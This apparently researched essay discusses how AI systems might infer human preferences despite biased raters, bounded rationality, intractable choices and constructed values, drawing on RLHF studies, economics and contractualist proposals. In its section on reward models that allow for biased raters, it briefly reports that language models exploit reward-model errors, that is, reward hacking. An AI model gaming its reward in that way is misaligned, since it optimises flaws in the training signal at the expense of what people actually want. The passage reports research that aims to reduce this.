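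These results assume that a quick choice indicates a strong preference, but the raters who seldom check choose quickly because they usually skip the check. Suppose they take 60 seconds when they check and 5 seconds when they don't. The average end point is 0.3 × ½ − 0.7 × ½ = −0.2 and the average time is 21.5 seconds, so the method still favors B. If the developers knew that checking takes about a minute, they could count only the slow choices, all of which favor A. But people also choose slowly when two answers are almost equally good, so response times are hard to interpret without knowing roughly what the rater was doing.

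### Reward models that allow for biased raters

In 2026, several researchers tried to make reward models less dependent on perfect raters. A statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), explains that some methods give each rater their own β, but this is still too restrictive because one person can be reliable on some prompts and unreliable on others. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) restrict the form of the reward model so that it relies less on length and style, without modeling the rater's thinking. They report that language models then exploit the reward model's errors less.

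Horter and colleagues went further and set β separately for every comparison. They asked a language model, the judge, how likely it was that the rater's choice reflected a cognitive bias, then calculated

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k · (θ − D)))

D is the judge's estimate, θ is the level at which a choice starts to lose influence, and k sets how sharply that influence falls. Suppose three raters choose a biased answer and one chooses the correct answer. If the formula gives β = 0.1 for the biased choices and 0.9 for the correct one, the best-fitting scores put the correct answer 1.68 ahead. If β were 1 for all four raters, the correct answer would be 1.10 behind.

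The researchers tested this on about 29,000 questions designed to trigger biases such as anchoring. Each question had one correct and one biased answer, and simulated raters chose the biased one three times out of four. The researchers then trained Mistral-7B, a small language model, on the resulting rewards. Before this training it answered 42.4% of test questions correctly. Training with a fixed β reduced this to about 1.7%, while training with the adjusted β raised it to 67.6%. The advantage remained when biased choices were more or less common:

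| Biased choices for each correct one | Correct answers, fixed β | Correct answers, adjusted β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Allowing for bias greatly improved the trained system, at least with simulated raters. The method gives a rater's choice more weight when the judge finds it unbiased, but it isn't really a model of how a rater thinks. In a Boltzmann model, β describes the rater before they choose, whereas here it depends on which answer they chose, so the probabilities of the two possible choices no longer add up to 1.

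Much of the information about which answer is correct comes from the judge. The method improved accuracy by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β for the 21 biases that the judge recognized more than 85% of the time, but by at most 1 point for the four it recognized less than 55% of the time. The method might do less well with real raters, whose mistakes may not match a known bias.

### What language models assume about people

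If a language model is to judge raters or describe their beliefs, it matters what the model assumes about human thinking. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, asked five models to predict people's choices between gambles. They compared the predictions with people's real choices in 9,831 problems, and with a rule that always picks the gamble with the highest average payoff. These are the correlations when the models reasoned step by step:

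| | With the highest average payoff | With people's real choices |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.48 | – |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |

The models predicted that people would follow the rule far more closely than people actually do. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead, its predictions were closer to the humans' choices.

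Liu and colleagues also tested how models infer preferences from choices. The models saw 47 choices, such as someone taking one candy instead of two others, and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the person liked a particular candy. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ranking. But people interpret each other's choices as if those choices were rational, so a model can match their judgments while making the same mistake. This is a problem for methods that use agreement with human observers as evidence of accuracy, as Evans and colleagues did with the donut walks.

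Some newer language models make a similar assumption in games. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100. In one version, the player closest to two thirds of the average wins. If everyone reasoned perfectly, they would all pick 0, but if the others average 30, the best choice is about 20. The models treated their opponents as more sophisticated than human players do. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that they often lose because they play "too smart".

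Other evidence points the other way. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives*, Shrestha, Gupta and colleagues found that the best recent models predict players' actions in one social game almost as accurately as people do. ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, which Horter and colleagues used as a judge for a smaller set of questions, picked out the more biased of two answers 98% of the time. A model may therefore recognize a textbook bias when asked about it, but not expect people to show it otherwise. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models make more human-like choices themselves in tasks about preferences, but often give rational answers in tasks about beliefs. The models that Liu and colleagues and Alekseenko and colleagues tested are much less advanced than those of late 2026, so the tendency may be weaker or stronger now.

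### Helping the rater instead of modeling the rater

Developers could also keep the formula and improve the ratings. If the raters in the first example checked 60% of the time instead of 30%, they would choose A 60% of the time. The fitted difference would be ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ +0.41, so plain Bradley-Terry would correctly score A higher. Xing favors this approach, arguing that learning depends on how much attention goes into the ratings, not on how many there are. Help for raters is useful to the extent that it lets them notice differences they would otherwise miss.

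*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* argues for getting people to judge as the formula assumes, because people differ and some influences on them are hard to model, so even a good model of human judgment will be somewhat inaccurate. Besides rewording the question, the researchers tried showing people the total reward or the regret of each sequence, and training people to judge by one of the two. Both methods made people's judgments follow the intended standard closely. But showing people these values requires already knowing the reward function, and for one of the two standards, the effect of training did not carry over to a new task, perhaps because the procedure was too tiring.

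Other proposals change who rates what. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many cheap ratings based on partial information with a few expensive ones from raters who see everything, or letting raters question the system about what it did. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) recommends splitting ratings into separate dimensions, each with its own procedure. Developers could then ask experts whether an answer is correct and ordinary users whether it is pleasant to read, so that pleasant writing could no longer make up for a wrong answer.

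I think the case for better ratings is stronger when a rater could find the flaw with more time or help. A model of an inattentive rater needs another source for the missing information, such as the judge in Horter and colleagues' experiment or a measurement of how often raters check. Developers could measure this by including some comparisons with a known error, but they would then be paying for careful checking anyway. Better conditions help less when raters can't judge the answer at all. Lang and Forré give the example of an attempted proof that the rater can't verify. More time wouldn't help this rater, but a system that modeled the rater as guessing could avoid treating their approval as evidence that the proof is correct.

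## Whether limits on thinking also limit what people value

So far, computational limits have applied only to the planner, and a person could want anything. Some researchers argue that these limits also restrict what people want. An observer who accepted this claim could rule out some reward functions before seeing any behavior. Limits on the planner alone would not justify this. If the claim is false, however, the observer would rule out things that people want but can't achieve without help.

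### Decisions that split into separate parts

The most exact result of this kind comes from economics. Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, considers a person who has many decisions to make at once, like a shopper in a large grocery store or an investor with dozens of assets. Chance may affect how each decision turns out. The first theorem assumes P ≠ NP and applies to anyone whose choices meet three conditions:

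- The choices always maximize the expected value of some continuous utility function.
- The time they take grows only polynomially with the length of the description of the options.
- Swapping the results of two decisions makes no difference to the person, as when both results are sums of money.

Camara proves that this person's utility function must be a sum with a separate term for each decision:

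u(x₁, …, xₙ) = f(x₁) + … + f(xₙ)

Under these three conditions, the result of one decision never changes the value of another, so the person loses nothing by making each decision on its own. Economists call deciding this way narrow bracketing. The conditions are severe, because an investor who cares only about total income meets them only by being indifferent to risk, valuing $50 for certain exactly as much as an even chance of $100.

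Most people's wants don't split up like this. In an example adapted from Camara, someone can win an apple and a pear on a single coin toss, and chooses heads or tails separately for each fruit. They can eat only one fruit before the other spoils, so a second adds nothing. It's best to choose heads for one and tails for the other, which guarantees a fruit. Someone who brackets narrowly sees two separate even chances, so they may choose heads for both and get nothing half the time.

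The best plan is obvious with two fruits, but with many decisions it can be NP-hard to find. In the earlier example, a host has requests about a guest list, such as "invite Ann or leave out Bob". Even if each request mentions only two people, finding the list that satisfies the most requests is NP-hard. Camara turns this problem into a gamble. A computer draws one request at random, and each decision to invite someone or leave them out wins a fruit if it satisfies that request. Since only one fruit counts, a list that satisfies 8 requests out of 10 is worth 0.8. Anyone who always chose the best gamble would therefore find the best guest list. Camara finds a similar translation for every symmetric utility function that doesn't split into separate terms.

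A second theorem drops the symmetry condition but relies on a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP. It allows some decisions to depend on each other. For example, someone choosing where to live can work out which sunscreen and winter coat they would buy in each place, then compare the places. Camara limits how complex these dependencies can be. If a line joins any two decisions that affect each other's value, the limit applies to the largest possible number of connected groups of decisions in which every group has a line to every other. That number can grow only as fast as the logarithm of the number of decisions, so going from a thousand decisions to a million would only about double it.

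People often bracket narrowly. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (Ellis and Freeman, 2020) reports experiments on investing, sharing money and shopping in which narrow bracketing best described 74% of participants, while only 13% seemed to consider their decisions together. In the shopping experiment, the researchers set the value of each combination of goods, so participants who bracketed narrowly there were falling short of a known goal rather than expressing a taste.

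### Wanting one thing and revealing another

Camara distinguishes a person's objective, which is what they care about for its own sake, from the utility function that fits their choices. The theorems restrict only the utility function, so they don't show that people can only want things that split up in these ways.

Suppose an investor's objective is the square root of their total income, so each extra dollar matters less than the one before. They make 100 investments. For each, they pick one of 100 equally likely events, exactly one of which will happen, and the investment pays $1 if they picked that event. If they pick a different event each time, they get $1 for certain, which is worth √1 = 1. If they pick the same event every time, they have a 1% chance of $100, which is worth 0.01 × √100 = 0.1. Someone who brackets narrowly sees no difference, because each investment has a 1% chance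 of paying $1 either way, so they could end up with a tenth of the best possible value.

The investor does better with a simple rule of deciding about one investment at a time, taking account of earlier decisions and ignoring later ones. After picking one event, they prefer a new one for the next investment, because a second dollar on the same event is worth less. In this example the rule finds the best plan, and Camara proves that for a large class of objectives it always achieves at least half of the best possible value. But no continuous utility function fits the choices it produces. Camara calls the general problem a choice trilemma. For many objectives, no way of choosing is at once tractable, consistent with a utility function and guaranteed to achieve a fixed share of the best possible value however many decisions there are.

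A person can look irrational while serving their own goals well. Someone else's choices may fit a utility function perfectly but serve that person's goals badly, and a system that relied on choices because they were consistent would infer the wrong goals from them.

The theorems also concern ways of choosing that work for every set of options, however large. Someone can memorize the best answer for any particular set, so no finite list of choices is intractable. In *Tractable Choice*, Camara describes a method that finds the best option within a minute in 99% of cases and returns a worse one in the rest. This is quick and sensible, but it isn't rational under the standard definition, and Camara concludes that economists need a more flexible one. Camara also cites a 2011 paper by Federico Echenique and colleagues, who showed that any finite record of a consumer's purchases that fits some utility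 function also fits a tractable one. An observer therefore never has to attribute an intractable preference to a consumer, but consumers may still have such preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, citing Camara, suggest that resource rationality makes intractable utility functions less plausible as descriptions of what people prefer. In a note, they accept that a person could still have such preferences. For example, someone might prefer road networks that allow a short tour of every town, even though checking whether a network allows one is NP-hard.

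### Caring only about what we can comprehend

In *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?* (AI Alignment Forum, 2025), Q Home proposes that people by default care only about things they could, in principle, easily influence or comprehend. Q Home argues that if something was too hard to grasp, people couldn't have pursued it in the past, so it couldn't have become one of their values. New values grow out of old ones, so even a complicated value has to resemble a simpler one. On this view, people are likely to care about diamonds, less likely to care about the individual atoms in them, and least likely to care about quantum entanglements between those atoms and other objects.

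Q Home wants to use this principle to keep AI systems from doing harm, without first teaching them everything people value. For instance, a system would be allowed to paint a car pink, but not to make it look pink by steering water droplets in the air, because people can't easily follow or control the droplets.

In the comments, TsviBT objects that human values are provisional and reach beyond what people now understand. For example, friends can always surprise each other, which is part of the point of friendship. Q Home replies that people who seem to care about something incomprehensible care about properties of it that they do comprehend. For instance, we can want a random number generator to keep running its current program, whatever that is, even if we can't predict any of its numbers. TsviBT answers that this describes how people pursue their values over short periods, not the values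 themselves.

Another commenter, Davidmanheim, points out that people sought delicious food for millennia without understanding the chemistry of food or how the brain responds to it. Q Home answers that caring about a taste is different from caring about the chemicals that produce it. Under Q Home's definition, a caveman comprehends the cloud of atoms that makes up a spear, because he knows how a spear behaves. This definition meets the objection but makes the principle much weaker. The principle still rules out caring about entanglements for their own sake, but it allows friendship, good food and nearly everything else people say they want.

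The principle also needs a measure of what is easy. Charlie Steiner comments that something simple in an AI system's internal language may be complicated in a human one, and that new technology changes what is easy to influence. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about simplicity has the same problem of depending on the language used.

A fourth commenter, TristanTrim, wants to improve their own mind so that they can care about things they can't yet grasp. Q Home replies that the principle only has to hold for people's current values, since the aim is a system that safely carries out limited tasks. But TristanTrim's wish to be able to care about more things is itself a current value, and a system that protected only what they now comprehend could hinder it.

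### Which moral theories people can follow

Many people want to act morally, which can also take a lot of computation. In *On the computational complexity of ethics*, Stenseke (2024) examines three families of moral theory and finds intractable problems in all of them.

Consequentialism judges actions by their results. Finding the combination of actions with the best results is as hard as finding the best pizza, and it also requires predicting what each action will cause.

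Deontology judges actions by rules. Obeying a fixed rule such as "never lie" is quick, but someone has to choose the rules. Game theorists can quickly find a stable arrangement, in which nobody gains by being the only one to change course, but finding the stable arrangement with the largest joint benefit is NP-hard.

Virtue ethics asks people to develop a good character, partly through experience. Stenseke treats this as a problem of learning from examples, for which a standard formula gives the number of examples a learner needs:

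n = (1/ε) · ln(|H| / δ)

Here |H| is the number of candidate rules, ε is the error rate the learner will accept, and δ is the chance that the learner's error exceeds ε. A learner choosing among a million candidate rules for picking out courageous acts needs about 336 examples if ε and δ are both 5%. Even with so few examples, finding a rule that fits them can be intractable.

Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, given the usual conjectures, and proposes the moral tractability thesis, which is that computational tractability constrains moral behavior, problem-solving and thought. Researchers in psychology can use the thesis to decide which theories of moral thinking to take seriously. It also implies that an ethical theory meant to guide people shouldn't demand calculations they can't perform. The thesis is relevant to blame too, since a person who did harm because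 the problem was too hard for them may not have acted wrongly.

The thesis limits what a moral theory can require of someone, but not what is good. Stenseke notes the tension between theories as ideal standards and as practical guides, and says that a person might better meet one theory's standard by following another. A consequentialist, for example, might produce better results by keeping promises than by calculating the effects of each one.

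### The fairest division of an estate

Suppose an executor has to divide a dead woman's belongings between her two daughters and wants their shares to be as equal as possible. The five items are worth $8,000, $7,000, $6,000, $5,000 and $4,000. The executor goes from the most to the least valuable and gives each item to whichever daughter has less so far. One daughter ends up with $17,000 and the other with $13,000. Each would have received $15,000 if the executor had given one daughter the two most valuable items and the other daughter the remaining three.

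A patient executor would find the equal split of five items, but 40 items can be divided in about 550 billion ways, and finding the most equal division is NP-hard in general. So an executor with a large estate may want the fairest division but have no practical way to be certain of finding it.

The executor still wants a fair division. They can say what would make one division fairer than another, can compare any two by adding up a few numbers, and would switch to a more equal one if someone pointed it out. These are ordinary signs of wanting something, and none of them requires the ability to find the best division.

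The arguments above are compatible with the executor wanting an equal division. In Camara's terms, equality is the executor's objective, and the utility function that fits their choices may differ from that objective or may not exist. Q Home's principle allows the executor to want equality because they understand what it is. Under Stenseke's thesis, we shouldn't blame the executor for failing to find the best division, but we can still call it the best.

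In a harder version of the problem, the executor may not recognize success. If the shares are exactly equal, the executor can see that no division is fairer, but if the best division leaves a difference of $10, the executor may find it and never know that nothing better exists. The executor could still want the fairest division, just as a parent can want a child to be happy long after the parent's death.

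A person's inability to compute something therefore doesn't show that they don't value it, and a system that assumed it did would do badly where it could help most. A computer can search far more divisions than an executor can. But if the system gave the goal of an equal split an initial probability of zero, Bayes' rule would keep it at zero whatever the executor said or did. A lower initial probability, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest, is safer because evidence can overcome it.

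### The case for correcting mistakes

Once a system knows that the executor wants equal shares, it could recommend the division they would choose with unlimited time. The case for doing so is strong here because the executor used the item-by-item method only to get equal shares. A system that treated the method as part of what they want would preserve an error they would be glad to fix. Oprea and Wakker would make a similar correction to people's choices about risk.

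Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a general form of this approach, in which a system serves the preferences a person would have if they were better informed. A model of limited thinking helps because it gives more weight to decisions people made after thinking longer.

The approach becomes less reliable the further it goes beyond what a person has considered. The executor can check a proposed split in a minute, but nobody can check a claim about what they would want after a thousand years of reflection, and any mistake in the assumed planner would affect the answer. In reply to Q Home, Davidmanheim makes the related point that people can judge the options they encounter, but these judgments are less informative about options further from their present experience.

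### Preferences that form during the choice

Unlimited thinking might also fail to produce a single answer. Suppose the estate includes a piano that only one daughter plays. The executor has never considered how much her playing should count against the piano's price, and decides only while dividing the estate. Until then, "the fairest division" has no definite meaning, so no amount of computation could find it.

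Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people generally construct their preferences from reasons and values, which sometimes don't settle a choice. In their example, someone must choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The person may prefer neither option and yet not find them equally good. If so, a small bonus for one option wouldn't settle the choice, whereas it would if the options were equally good. People can also change what they value on purpose, for example by practicing an art to appreciate it better. Two equally thoughtful versions of the same person could then end up with different preferences, and a system would need a reason to serve one version rather than the other.

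Even so, not every shortcut is a preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modeling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by several separate standards, weighs those standards against each other as far as they can, and then decides what to do. The executor's prices and the daughters' feelings about the piano belong to the first stage, the weight of those feelings to the second, and the search for an equal split to the third. A system can take over the search without replacing any of the executor's judgments. If it also chose how much the piano's sentimental value should count, it would be making a decision the executor has not yet made.

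The search and the weighing are not always easy to separate. A tired executor might ignore the daughters' feelings out of indifference, or because keeping track of prices took all the executor's attention. In the second case, the limit on thinking affected the weighing as well as the search. A system could remind the executor about the piano and see whether the answer changes, but the reminder might also help create the preference it was meant to reveal.

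### Serving a role or an agreement

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences should not be the general target for AI systems. They accept a single reward function for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade one value off against another. A system that helps someone over many years and in many areas of life should instead meet the standards of a good assistant, and the people it affects should negotiate those standards.

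A good assistant to the executor would presumably point out a more equal split, ask about the piano and leave the decision to them. The assistant would still have to work out what the executor was trying to do, so this proposal makes inference from behavior less decisive but still necessary. Negotiated standards also run into computational limits, because determining what everyone would agree to can take more time and information than anyone has.

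Levine, Franklin and colleagues, in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, address this problem. Contractualism holds that people should act on terms that everyone affected would agree to under fair conditions. Since a system can rarely work out the ideal agreement, it should approximate it with a set of cheaper methods. It could bring people together to negotiate, simulate their negotiation, ask what would happen if everyone acted in a certain way, or apply a rule from an earlier agreement. The system chooses the method m that maximizes

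E[ Δu₁ · Δu₂ · … · Δu_N ] − C(m)

Each Δu is how much one person gains compared with having no agreement, and C(m) is the cost of the method. Multiplying the gains favors agreements that benefit everyone, since the product is zero if anyone gains nothing. With invented numbers for the two daughters, the calculation could look like this:

| Method | Daughters' gains | Product | Cost | Net benefit |
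|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apply a rule: take turns choosing | 4 and 4 | 16 | 1 | 15 |
| Simulate their negotiation | 6 and 5 | 30 | 8 | 22 |
| Bring them together to negotiate | 6 and 6 | 36 | 18 | 18 |

The system should simulate the negotiation. If a smaller estate halved all the gains, the products would fall to a quarter of their size, and the rule would be best.

However, the formula has a weakness in that its ranking of methods can depend on the units used. If we count every gain and cost in units half as large, all these numbers double, but the products quadruple. Bringing the daughters together then scores 144 − 36 = 108 and simulating their negotiation scores 120 − 16 = 104, so the highest-scoring method changes even though the situation is the same. Levine and colleagues offer the formula as only one way to make their idea precise, and a working system would need a better way to compare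 costs with benefits.

Levine and colleagues also ran an experiment with two of the methods, applying rules and simulating a negotiation. They report that an AI model can be steered towards either method, and that the two differ in computation and accuracy. They also report that a simple prompt can encourage the model to weigh effort against accuracy when choosing between them. This supports the claim that a system can vary how hard it thinks about a moral problem. It does not settle whether an ideal agreement is the right thing to approximate, and they say that researchers with other moral ideals could use the same approach.

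In their framework, a shortcut usually replaces a better answer that would take too much computation to find. But people can also agree on the shortcut itself, since they can negotiate which simple rules to follow. If the daughters had agreed to take turns, a system that found a more equal division should offer it to them and let them decide whether to keep to their agreement. Nobody agreed to the executor's item-by-item method, so the system has no such reason to preserve the method's result.
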